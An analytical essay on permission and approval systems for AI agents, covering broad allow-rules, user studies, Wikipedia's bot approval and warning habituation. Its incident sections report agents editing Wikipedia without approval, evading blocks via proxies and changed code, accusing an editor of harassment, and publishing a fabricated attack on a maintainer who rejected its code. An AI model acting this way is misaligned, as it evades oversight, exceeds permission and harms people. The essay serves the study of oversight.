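Many Claude Code users have written rules so broad that they allow almost anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually written an allow-rule for shell commands. It reports that 5% allowed any shell command outright and another 43% had rules for interpreters, such as "any Python command". If these are shares of all active users, which is the natural reading, about 97% of the people who had written a rule had written one of these broad ones; if they are shares of the rule-writers, just under half had. Anthropic also reports that the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

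A rule that allows any Python command barely restricts an agent, because Python is an interpreter, which carries out whatever instructions the agent gives it. Those instructions could add up a column of figures, but they could also delete a folder, send a file to another computer or start a different program.

The same problem can arise with admission to a meeting, where two allowlist entries may name their agents equally precisely but differ in how much they permit. An entry for a simple notetaker permits recording and transcription, which its users can roughly foresee. An agent such as Claude Meetings answers questions and works on documents during the call, so its entry permits a much wider range of conduct.

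In the June data, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Bypassing prompts can be sensible in an isolated environment, where the agent cannot do damage. Anthropic's documentation advises using the mode only in such environments, and some of these sessions may have run in one. Clicking "don't ask again" can also be sensible if the rule it creates is narrow.

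Anthropic published these figures, along with a 97% approval rate for prompts and an experiment on 1,053 testers, to explain why it was making automated review the default. It had an interest in showing that manual permissions work badly. Still, Anthropic treats broad rules as a hazard in its own product. When automated review is on, Claude Code suspends allow-rules that would permit arbitrary code, because commands matching them would otherwise skip the review. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

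A broad allow-rule can be reasonable if something else sets the limits. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) includes a settings file that allows every shell command, then denies web tools, a few download commands and access to some private files. This works as a denylist, since any shell command the rules don't block can run, but the file also turns on the sandbox. Anyone assessing this setup should therefore look mostly at what the sandbox permits, because the long list of rules restricts less than it seems to.

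Prompts seem to be one reason lists widen. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, asked 16 users of AI agents about their habits before a trial of a new permission system. Thirteen used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read the prompts carefully. The sample is small, but users have an understandable incentive to choose the broadest rule, because it prevents the most interruptions and its harms may not appear until much later.

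### What happened when people wrote their own rules

Yan tested whether people are better protected when they set rules in advance. The study recruited US adults who did not work in the software industry, and 113 remained after exclusions. Each supervised an AI assistant through one simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks it had been given, and the other seven overreached:

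- calling the airport to confirm a flight
- buying $12 travel insurance
- buying a $25 airport lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- reading private messages
- posting publicly that the user was travelling

Participants used one of three permission designs. The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model had already reviewed the actions, allowing eight and referring ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

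| | Case-by-case approval | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group with case-by-case approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed most of the necessary actions.

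Most of the rules postponed the decision. The 35 participants wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 "never" and 10 "allow". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories. The assistant then attempted 245 overreaching actions in this group (seven for each person), and 199 of them produced a prompt. Participants approved 133 of these and refused 66. Of the other 46, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through, so 148 overreaching actions went ahead in total.

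These counts suggest that the shortfall came from how people answered the prompts, not from the rules. If the third group had refused prompted actions as often as the first group did, about 60% of the time, those refusals and the 31 automatic blocks would have stopped about 150 of the 245 actions. That is 61%, slightly better than case-by-case approval.

The study did not ask participants for their reasons, so it is unclear why they approved so much more. Writing rules may have made them feel they had already taken precautions. Or the most cautious people may have chosen "never", which would leave more permissive people to answer the prompts. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the group blocked less even when its automatic blocks are counted. Yan's comparison of approval rates was also exploratory.

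The rules that did decide cases in advance blocked 31 of 46 overreaching actions, about two thirds, while participants refused only a third of those they were asked about. People who chose "never" may have been more careful anyway, so the rules may not account for the whole difference. The "never" rules also blocked 11 necessary actions. Both actions that accessed private information were overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked them without stopping any necessary work. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for it, and 23 chose "ask", which was understandable because they could not have known what the assistant would attempt.

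The rules also saved less attention than you would expect from the drop in prompts. Participants with rules saw about seven fewer prompts than those who approved every action, but five of those seven came from actions that ran automatically because they belonged to no category. People's own choices saved them only about two prompts each. Participants with rules spent 13 seconds less on average, but this was not statistically reliable. Yan expects the savings to build up over longer use, since people write the rules only once. That seems right as long as the rules need little revision.

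The study has several limits. Participants spent about 11 minutes on a simulation in which they could not lose money or data. The four categories were broad, and people might have written more decisive rules if they could have named a recipient or a spending limit. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after the initial random assignment. The results were similar without them (differences of 25.0 and 19.0 points), but only 16 people with rules remained in that analysis. The designs also differed in several ways, so the experiment compares whole systems and does not isolate the effect of writing rules.

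The definition of overreach is also open to question. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task had not called for it, even if the participant would have welcomed it. All 31 people in the rules group who received a prompt about phoning the airport approved the call, and it is hard to say they were wrong. It is more troubling that 17 of the 23 people in this group who were asked whether the assistant could read their private messages agreed, compared with 12 of 34 in the case-by-case group.

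Yan's participants judged actions, so their approval rates may not apply to decisions about entry. But an "ask" rule works the same way in both cases. The default Teams setting, which holds detected bots in the lobby until someone admits them, is an "ask" rule that an organisation sets for its meeting organisers. It leaves the decision to whoever is hosting the call, though the organisation may think it has a policy on notetakers.

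An "ask" setting does not always produce a question. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot, set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking, apparently because a model had inferred permission from the researchers' request. Drafting an email does little harm, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably have expected a prompt.

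### Narrower entries

A standing rule saves attention only when it settles a case in advance, so it needs to fit the cases it covers. Li and colleagues built ConLeash to make well-fitting rules easier to create. It works with agents that connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. When a user approves an action, ConLeash offers several scopes for the permission. For example, a user whose agent tries to search for pricing data can allow searches only within the sales folder. If the agent later tries to search her whole home directory, ConLeash prompts her again. An ordinary "Always Allow" rule for the search tool would permit both searches.

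Li and colleagues replayed 50 work sessions from six developers and found 291 points at which an agent went beyond what the user had previously authorised. "Always Allow" for a whole tool flagged none of them, while ConLeash, the researchers' own software, flagged 278. The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers identified these points using the same definition of a boundary that ConLeash applies. The zero is still informative, because a permission for a whole tool allows harmful uses along with harmless ones, however carefully the user considered the first request.

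The 16 people in the trial also seemed more willing to grant lasting permissions when they could limit them. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% when the only lasting option covered the entire tool. This gives some support to the idea that Yan's participants chose "ask" because the categories were too broad. But Li and colleagues measured which permissions people granted, while Yan's main result is about which unwanted actions people stopped. A narrow rule that sends every exception to a prompt still relies on the user to answer that prompt well.

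Software developers seem to want narrower controls too. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 56.1% wanted finer control over what agents can do or reach, and 22.4% refused to give blanket permission. One respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to watch them constantly. An interviewee reported giving an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent changed other projects as well.

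Yan suggests that after someone repeatedly approves messages to the same recipient, a system could propose a rule for that recipient. Salerno and colleagues are wary of treating past approvals as preferences, because practitioners told them they click through familiar prompts when tired or under pressure to deliver. A third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful over time.

The two views are compatible if the software only proposes the rule and a person decides whether to adopt it. Past approvals indicate which requests come up often, and so where a rule would save the most effort, but they are weak evidence that the person wants to permit those requests in future. The proposal is another prompt, and a tired user may accept it without reading it. But it comes once instead of dozens of times, and in a shared space it could go to whoever is responsible for the allowlist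 instead of someone who is busy with other work.

### Expiry, review and ownership

Lists accumulate old permissions because adding an entry solves an immediate problem and removing one rarely does. An expiry date removes old entries without anyone having to remember. In Claude Code, permission to edit files ends with the session, but a "don't ask again" for a shell command has no end date. ConLeash's rules don't support limits such as "allow for today". For a meeting agent, a natural expiry date would be the end of the project or contract that brought it in. But an expiry date can suddenly lock out an agent that is still welcome, and if this happens often, administrators will be tempted to set the dates far in the future.

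Users can't always withdraw a permission. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems for controlling agents and found only six that clearly let users change or revoke permissions later, two of them only between sessions. Commercial agents generally did better, but Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, didn't let users revoke a session's access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without that access, but a reopened session still had it. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, users could remove the access permanently only through the operating system's own controls, where available, or by uninstalling the app.

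Periodic review catches permissions that have no end date. Tufts reviews apps it has approved and removes them as needed. Zoom gives administrators a report of the automated tools that have accessed meeting content on their account in the past 30 days. An approved tool that never appears in the report is a good candidate for removal, though 30 days may be too short for a tool that people need only at the end of term. Usage alone doesn't justify keeping a tool on the list, since an agent that everyone uses may still send recordings somewhere it shouldn't, and its maker may have changed it since it was approved.

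A reviewer also needs to know why an entry exists. Zoom's activity log records which users have approval for a tool and when they received it, but this doesn't show what the tool was for. It would help to record the entry's purpose, the meetings or projects it covers, and the name of someone responsible for it. If that person leaves and nobody takes over, the organisation has a good reason to remove the entry. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees similarly wanted a permanent place to see which permissions are active for coding agents.

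Whoever writes a list should also check that the software still holds it. In July 2026, a Zoom customer reported that blocked apps no longer appeared in the setting that controls which apps may join meetings (mmprojects, 2026, *Zoom SDK Approve/Block List Issue*). A Zoom employee referred the question to another forum, and it is unclear whether the apps had become unblocked or had only disappeared from view. If a denylist loses its entries, the bots it named can come back, and the only change hosts notice may be a few more names in the meeting.

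## Application, trial and review by a community

English-language Wikipedia requires a statement of what a bot is for and who is responsible for it before the bot may start work on articles. An allowlist entry often records neither. Wikipedia's process takes much longer than a decision in a meeting lobby because other editors can first question the request and watch the bot work.

Wikipedia's bot policy holds bots to high standards because they can edit far faster than people, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and a malfunction can cause severe disruption. Volunteers in the Bot Approvals Group decide which bots may run. They are editors with programming experience, and the community approves their membership.

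### From request to bot flag

The person who will run the bot first files a public written request. In it, they state exactly what the bot will do, whether it runs automatically, and how often and how fast it runs, and they link to discussions where other editors have agreed the task is worth doing. The applicant should be an editor in good standing with experience in that type of task. The gatekeeper can see from the request who the sponsor is and what the bot is for, which a name in a meeting lobby doesn't show, and editors can later compare the description with what the bot does.

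Anyone in the community can then comment or ask questions. The group often asks applicants to notify the editors whose pages the bot would affect, because agreement among a few people on a quiet page has frequently led to controversy. This gives affected people a say, whereas a meeting lobby leaves out participants other than the organiser.

Next, a member of the group typically approves a short trial and sets its terms. The operator supervises the bot, reviews its edits and repairs its mistakes, and the bot has to run slowly enough for others to check its work. If problems appear, the group can extend the trial. Unlike a meeting host, who has to guess how a notetaker will behave, Wikipedia's reviewers can judge the bot by its trial edits.

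How well a trial predicts later edits depends on the bot. A traditional bot applies the same code to every page, so 50 good edits are decent evidence about the next thousand. An agent built on a language model may behave quite differently on an unusual page or in response to an angry message, and its operator can change the model or the instructions after the trial. The trial is still useful, but editors would need to repeat it after significant changes.

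Approval covers only the stated task. If a bot has approval to remove deleted categories from articles, its operator needs new approval before it removes deleted files. Small fixes don't need a new request. Task-by-task approval works well for narrow jobs, but a job like "improve articles about AI" would be hard to define with clear limits.

Once the group approves the task, a bureaucrat (an editor who can change account rights) gives the account a "bot" flag. The flag relaxes some technical limits and, by default, hides the bot's edits from the list of recent changes. Approval therefore reduces scrutiny of the bot's later edits. This is sensible once a bot has proved reliable, because its edits would otherwise swamp the list, but it means reviewers have to catch most of the problems during the trial.

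Any Wikipedia editor can ask for a bot's approval to be re-examined, which can lead to new conditions or the loss of approval. Administrators can block a bot that does something outside its approved task, and many bots have a stop button. Approval also expires if neither the bot nor its operator has been active for two years, so this rule does not suddenly lock out a bot still in use. Page histories preserve earlier versions, so editors can also undo a bad edit.

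The group can also approve requests without proper scrutiny. It may approve simple, uncontroversial tasks without a trial, especially for operators it trusts. *BAG, CU nominations* (2008), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, reported that a self-nominated member had speedily approved a bot that broke the bot policy. The incident ended a trial of how members joined the group, and nominations moved to the page where editors consider new administrators, to get more community input.

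The policy includes no figures on how many requests the group declines or how often trials uncover faults. But Wikipedia archives closed requests publicly, so a researcher could count both.

### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. The account belonged to an AI agent that used Claude and ran on the self-hosted software OpenClaw. It also created new articles. In a blog post quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, the agent lists "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight".

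Nobody had applied for approval. The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial firm Covexent, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026). He thought Wikipedia was missing important material and that the agent could do a decent job of adding it. By the agent's account, it had instructions to edit Wikipedia but chose the articles itself and made the changes without human approval.

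Volunteers who patrol new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. According to The Wikipedian, the Long Bets article could have passed a casual review but not an expert one. The agent soon replied that it was an AI and added a notice to its user page. An editor then posted a string of text designed to halt Claude-based systems, and the agent stopped posting. An editor named Lebleu blocked the account under the rule against unapproved bots, according to ForkLog.

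Less than a week later, Lebleu asked what the agent's purpose had been. Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own talk pages, and the agent gave a long answer that named its alleged operator. An editor tried the stop text again, but it no longer worked. The agent's public code history suggested that the operator had changed the code in between.

The agent then posted a complaint accusing the editor of incivility and harassment. It described the questions about its operator as an attack on a private individual and asked any uninvolved editor to consider filing a formal complaint on its behalf. After that, it lost access to its talk page as well.

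The agent then wrote about the block on its blog and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In the blog post, it accepted the block ("I hadn't filed for approval, I was editing at scale, I got blocked. Fair") but objected to how editors had questioned it. Gizmodo reports that Jacobs said he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience, so the posts are poor evidence of what the agent would have done unprompted.

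A proper application would have avoided some of this. Under the bot policy, operators must be identifiable on the bot's user page and should not use the bot's account to answer messages about the bot. Editors would have known from the start whom to ask, and would not have had to work out whether the agent had broken Wikipedia's rule against revealing people's identities.

On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, an account called HermeneuticMind that was making AI-generated edits across a range of articles. It ignored warnings and used residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary home connections. The account went silent, and Wikipedia blocked it.

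Neither agent went through the approval process. Patrollers and other editors caught them after they had edited articles. ForkLog quotes one person who thought Wikipedia had been "very fortunate" that TomWikiAssist operated openly.

### Rules written for fast bots

Editors had been discussing AI agents since mid-February, in a thread that drew more than 140 comments. Some argued that the existing rule on "bot-like editing" already covered them. That rule applies to high-speed or large-scale edits that go against consensus or contain errors an attentive person would have avoided, whether a person or a program makes them. Others replied that an agent could cause trouble while editing no faster or more often than a person. According to The Wikipedian, TomWikiAssist did this, although the agent claimed to have been editing "at scale".

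The bot policy as a whole covers automated editing at any speed, so TomWikiAssist needed approval and there was a clear basis for blocking it. The gap was mainly in recognizing automated accounts. Somebody will probably look into an account that makes hundreds of similar edits in an hour, but an account that adds one passable article a day looks like an enthusiastic newcomer.

An application would probably have failed anyway. The policy generally bars unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling mistakes, and writing an encyclopedia article takes far more judgement than that. The restriction is sensible, but it gives the sponsor of an article-writing agent little reason to apply, since the likely result is a refusal and closer attention to what the agent does next.

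On 20 March, Wikipedia adopted a guideline that prohibits using large language models to generate or rewrite article content. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) explains that the previous guideline had only prohibited generating new articles from scratch. Lebleu proposed the change, and it received overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. Editors may still use a model to help with translation, or to suggest improvements to their own writing as long as it adds no content of its own.

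The new guideline depends on where the text came from, so editors can remove AI-generated text without first establishing whether a person or an agent posted it, which they often can't tell. One participant in the thread had pointed out that an agent and a human pretending to be one called for the same response. Someone still has to recognise that the text is AI-generated, however, and Lebleu was still discussing unreliable citations and evolving detection methods in October, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026).

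Wikipedia seems unlikely to let AI agents write articles soon. Its co-founder Jimmy Wales said in June that the site did not trust AI enough to give it a direct role in editing (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). He said newer models fabricated less but that the problem was still "very, very bad".

Agents have edited without approval anyway. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported such edits by agents that it believes OpenAI operated. Almost all were tests, and none were on pages that general readers see, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026) reports that some were potentially malicious attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. The foundation searched for this activity only after reports about OpenAI's agents elsewhere. It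 was concerned about how much effort the search had taken, and most shared spaces have nobody who could carry one out.

### The matplotlib dispute

Open-source software projects usually review the work itself. A contributor proposes a change, known as a pull request, which takes effect only if a maintainer merges it into the project. An ordinary Wikipedia edit, by contrast, can go live before anyone has looked at it. Reviewing changes first is safer, but somebody has to deal with every proposal.

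Matplotlib, a charting library for the programming language Python, has about 130 million downloads a month and relies on volunteer maintainers. They received so many poor AI-assisted contributions that they began to require a human in the loop who could show they understood the change. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, by Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, describes what happened when he enforced this rule in February 2026.

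An OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement for an issue the project had labelled "Good first issue". Willison (2026), a programmer who wrote about the dispute, called the request "clearly AI generated", and the agent's website identified it as an AI. Shambaugh closed the request because the project had reserved the issue for human contributors.

The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". It had searched his past contributions and personal information for material, and it presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised but kept sending code to other projects.

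At first nobody claimed the agent. Its operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously. The agent's log showed 59 hours of continuous activity, with the attack published eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the agent was running autonomously at the time, but it doesn't establish whether the operator had instructed the agent to retaliate against people who refused its work.

The agent's post argued that maintainers should judge code on its merits, whoever wrote it. Many people found this persuasive: about a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. The argument has some force for software that users only want to run faster. But Shambaugh had spent longer writing up the issue than he would have needed to fix it himself, because he wanted a beginner to learn from it. Even perfect code from an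 agent would have defeated that purpose. (The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to merge from anyone.)

Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a public reply. He was unusually well prepared because he understood how such agents worked and had already removed his personal information from data brokers. Another maintainer might have thought the post was by an obsessive person who knew where they lived.

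One attack is little evidence of how often agents retaliate. Still, a maintainer who has read about it may hesitate before closing the next agent's request, and no record would show that hesitation. Public review makes this worse because maintainers usually refuse requests under a name that anyone can look up. They can cite a written rule as their reason, but Shambaugh had one and the agent still attacked him. Projects could protect maintainers better by issuing refusals from a shared account, but contributors would then find it harder to hold anyone responsible for a bad decision.

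Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* suggests that if agents began writing the magazine's articles or taking part in actuaries' exams, the profession would probably identify and discipline the people behind them. An open-source project has much less power over an anonymous account, so the operator of an agent that misbehaves there faces less risk of being identified or disciplined.

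### Vouching and limits on pull requests

Some projects now check the contributor before looking at the code. In February 2026, Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool called Vouch. A project that uses it can require a trusted person to vouch for newcomers before they may contribute. Maintainers can also denounce an account to keep it out, and projects can use each other's lists.

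The same month, the code-hosting site GitHub introduced a blunter control that lets maintainers restrict pull requests to a project's existing collaborators or turn them off entirely.

Both approaches save maintainers from reading proposals by strangers. Vouching also gives people a reason to be careful about whom they recommend, since a bad recommendation could damage their reputation. But vouching establishes trust in an account, and the owner of a trusted account can later hand it to an agent. Both approaches also turn away capable newcomers who don't know anyone in the project. These false refusals are hard to count, because many of those newcomers will never submit their code.

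### What review costs and what it buys

"An AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day," Lebleu told Adair. Suppose an agent drafts an article every five minutes, and an editor needs 20 minutes to check each one. In a day the agent produces 288 drafts, which take 96 hours to check, or an eight-hour day for each of 12 volunteers. If the community instead checks 50 edits in a one-time trial, at 20 minutes each, the work takes about 17 hours. This saves a lot of time, provided the agent later behaves as it did in the trial.

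Advance approval is therefore most useful when an agent will do the same limited job for a long time. Its sponsor also has a reason to apply, since losing the account would waste the effort of getting it approved. Someone who needs only a few edits and can open another account after a block has little to gain from applying.

The requirement to apply can still help against agents that never apply. Wikipedia's administrators may block an unapproved bot immediately, without first showing that its edits were bad. TomWikiAssist maintained in a blog post that its edits were accurate and cited, but editors did not have to decide whether this was true before they stopped it.

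## Habituation to warnings and consent dialogs

Wikipedia's reviewers read a different application each time, but a meeting host sees much the same request whenever a bot arrives. That repetition can lead to habituation. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains the effect with a standard theory from neuroscience. When people first see something, they form a mental model of it, and the brain automatically compares later sightings with that model. If they match, people rely on the model and pay less attention until something changes.

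A person's memory of a repeated warning fades, so her response to it partly recovers after a pause. The brain also compares new warnings with remembered ones only loosely, so she may pay little attention to a warning she has never seen before because it looks like messages she has often dismissed.

People may click through a warning for reasons other than habituation. A tired person responds less to everything, including new things. Someone may also read the warning and reasonably ignore it because the last 50 were false alarms. In a 2012 laboratory study by Krol, Moroz and Sasse, which Vance and colleagues review, 81% of participants ignored a download warning, and 56% of those later blamed the warnings they saw every day. They may have stopped noticing warnings or learned that warnings are usually wrong.

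The remedy depends on why a person ignores warnings. A break helps someone who is tired, and changing how the warnings look can help someone who has habituated. Neither does much for someone who has good reason to ignore the warnings, in which case the warnings need to be more accurate.

### Five days in a scanner, three weeks on a phone

Vance and colleagues first scanned the brains of 15 people for half an hour a day on five consecutive days. During the scans, they looked at pictures of software, including 40 security warnings that each appeared four times a day, and rated how severe the warnings were. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest varied, for example by turning red or jiggling.

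An eye tracker counted how often each person's gaze settled on a new point. The average fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Activity in the brain's visual areas also fell with repetition, and both measures fell less for the warnings that varied. Attention partly recovered overnight, but by the fifth day the scans showed no significant recovery.

People may look less at a warning and still obey it, so the researchers also ran a field experiment. Each weekday for three weeks, students installed and ranked three apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. A warning before each installation listed what the app could do. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they should always refuse, such as "Delete your photos", and the instructions said that they might lose their course credit if they reviewed too many apps with these permissions.

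The 102 students in the analysis saw about five warnings a day, and more than a third listed a forbidden permission. They initially rejected 87% of these risky apps. After three weeks, students whose warning always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warning kept changing rejected 76%. The researchers' statistical model implies that the odds of rejecting a risky app halved about every 26 warnings with the fixed design and about every 58 with the changing one. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of rejection, although this was significant only on a one-sided test.

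These students knew which apps to refuse and had a reason to refuse them, yet by the end the fixed-design group was installing nearly half of the risky ones. Nothing bad happened to anyone who installed one, so the students may have concluded that the warnings didn't signal real danger. Vance and colleagues reply that students with changing warnings had the same harmless experience and still rejected more apps. This is a good reason to think that the warnings' appearance caused the 21-point gap between the groups. It doesn't explain why the rejection rate also fell by 11 points in the group with changing warnings, and some of that drop could be boredom or a reasonable inference that the apps were safe.

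### Dialogs that look alike

In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. They looked at how long users took and whether they opened the online help, to separate considered answers from automatic ones. Polite requests and button texts that made it clear the decision was voluntary both lowered the rate of consent. They concluded that people accept terms more blindly the more the dialog resembles a licence agreement, the legal text that most people click past when they install software.

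The sample is very large, and people who seek out a privacy tool are presumably more careful than most. But the experiment varied only the dialog and did not control how many licence agreements each person had already clicked through, so past exposure is a plausible explanation it did not test directly.

In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) controlled how many notifications people saw before a security warning. They asked 600 people to sort pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs. After each picture, participants had to dismiss a small notification showing their score before they could continue. Some saw the security warning after their first picture, before any notification, while others saw it after 14 notifications.

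Two of the warnings, a request for the user's location and a request to install a browser extension, looked like the notification. After the 14 notifications, about 46% of people granted the location request, compared with 25% of those who saw it first (percentages calculated from the reported odds). For the extension, the share rose from about 25% to 39%, but the evidence for this increase was borderline. Two other messages, about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet with macros, looked quite different from the notification, and people accepted them no more often after the notifications than before.

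To check for tiredness, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. After 14 notifications, people answered the location request about 1.1 seconds faster than at the start, but their response time to the duck had barely changed. If tiredness were the cause, their response to the duck should have changed too.

The experiment is less conclusive about how much the resemblance mattered. A request to save a program makes little sense to someone sorting pictures of Batman, and people may have refused it for that reason. The researchers also acknowledge that participants may have learned where to click. Still, a few minutes of routine notifications seem to have weakened the effect of a warning that was new to the task.

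Software companies encourage a consistent look across their products, which makes them easier to use. If a bot's admission request looks like the many other messages a host dismisses in the same program, she may already be habituated to it the first time she sees one.

### People who read the warning and carry on

Some warnings fail for reasons other than habituation. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions after the user pressed "Download", and the user could accept them all or cancel. In each group, 17% paid attention to the list during an installation.

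Paying attention to permissions would not have been enough for users to understand them. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed an app to do. In the laboratory, 42% of participants did not know that permissions existed. A differently coloured list might have drawn these participants' attention, but they would still have needed to learn what it meant.

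A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a specific time they had cancelled an installation because of its permissions. Felt and colleagues suggest that this careful minority could protect everyone else by writing reviews. This is less likely to work for a meeting, where the one person who understands the risk may not be the organiser and may not see the request.

The best evidence that people do heed warnings comes from *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), which recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to more than 25 million security warnings. Users continued past 7.2% of Firefox's malware warnings and 70.2% of Chrome's warnings that it could not verify a site's identity. The rates for the other four combinations of browser and warning type were between 9.1% and 33.0%.

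Malware warnings were almost always right, but a harmless website could easily trigger an identity warning if it was badly configured. It was therefore quite sensible for people to ignore identity warnings more often than malware warnings. Chrome users continued past 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted certificate issuer but only 57.4% of warnings about an expired certificate. These two warnings differed only in a short explanation, so some users were probably reading it.

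Akhawe and Felt conclude that a warning's design can have an enormous effect, but the gap between click-through rates for identity warnings in Firefox (33.0%) and Chrome (70.2%) is not a clean test of this. Firefox stored a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Someone who turned back from one site and visited another nine times would therefore have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also gave users no way past the warning on some important sites, such as PayPal, and this difference could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox's extra clicks probably explain little of the gap, because 84% of the people who made the first two of the three required clicks also made the third.

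Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues studied Chrome's malware warning further in *Your Reputation Precedes You*. Users clicked through about a fifth of these warnings, and their response depended partly on their browsing history and the site's reputation. Users who click through because they trust a familiar site may be making a mistake, since the site can be infected, but this is different from failing to see the warning.

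Laboratory studies may exaggerate how often people ignore warnings. Two earlier experiments with similar Firefox identity warnings found click-through rates of 55% to 80%, compared with 33% in the field. In one of them, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through. Experiments in which people answer requests from simulated AI agents may have the same problem.

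### Making people look at the important line

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tried to direct people's attention to the one line of a dialog that mattered. Participants thought they were reviewing online games. One game appeared to need new software, and a dialog named the publisher as either "Microsoft" or "Miicr0s0ft".

With an ordinary dialog, 61% of participants installed the software from the fake publisher and 63% installed it from the real one, so the publisher's name made almost no difference. When another group had to type the publisher's name before installing, 32% installed from the fake publisher and 60% from the real one. This is much better than discouraging all installs, because people still installed the real publisher's software nearly as often as with the ordinary dialog.

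Even so, 31 of the 96 people who had to type the fake name installed the software. Of those 31, 23 could later pick the name out of a list, so they had noticed it and accepted the software anyway. In pilot tests, people who did this often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

A forced wait was less selective. In a second experiment, a game requested either a harmless permission or access to every file on the computer. Lengthening the delay from five to ten seconds reduced approvals of the harmless and dangerous requests about equally. This suggests that a long enough wait mostly makes people give up, though each group had fewer than 40 people.

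These participants saw the dialog only once. In a third experiment, with 872 people, the researchers first wore down participants' attention by having them click "Yes" on one dialog after another for about two and a half minutes. A line in each dialog counted their progress, then changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. With the plain dialog, only 14% obeyed the instruction the first time it appeared, and about 60% never did.

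Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated this experiment in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014) and added groups that had seen fewer dialogs. With the plain version, the share of people who responded to the change fell to a third with more repetition. With two designs that made people interact with the changing line, more repetition did not reduce that share.

### How long the redesigns worked

A new design may work at first only because it is unfamiliar, so it matters how long each test lasted.

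| Change to the dialog | Length of test | Result after repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance changes at random | 15 weekdays | 76% of risky apps rejected, against 55% with a fixed design |
| Key line in black and yellow | Minutes | 15% noticed the new instruction at once, against 14% with the plain dialog |
| Animated highlight and a forced wait | Minutes | 59% noticed at once |
| User swipes across the key line | Minutes | 58% noticed at once |
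| User types out the key line | Minutes | 74% noticed at once |

The black and yellow line worked well in the first experiment, when people saw it once, and cut installations from the fake publisher to 39%. After a few minutes of repetition, it was practically no better than the plain dialog. A company that tested such a design only on new users would wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

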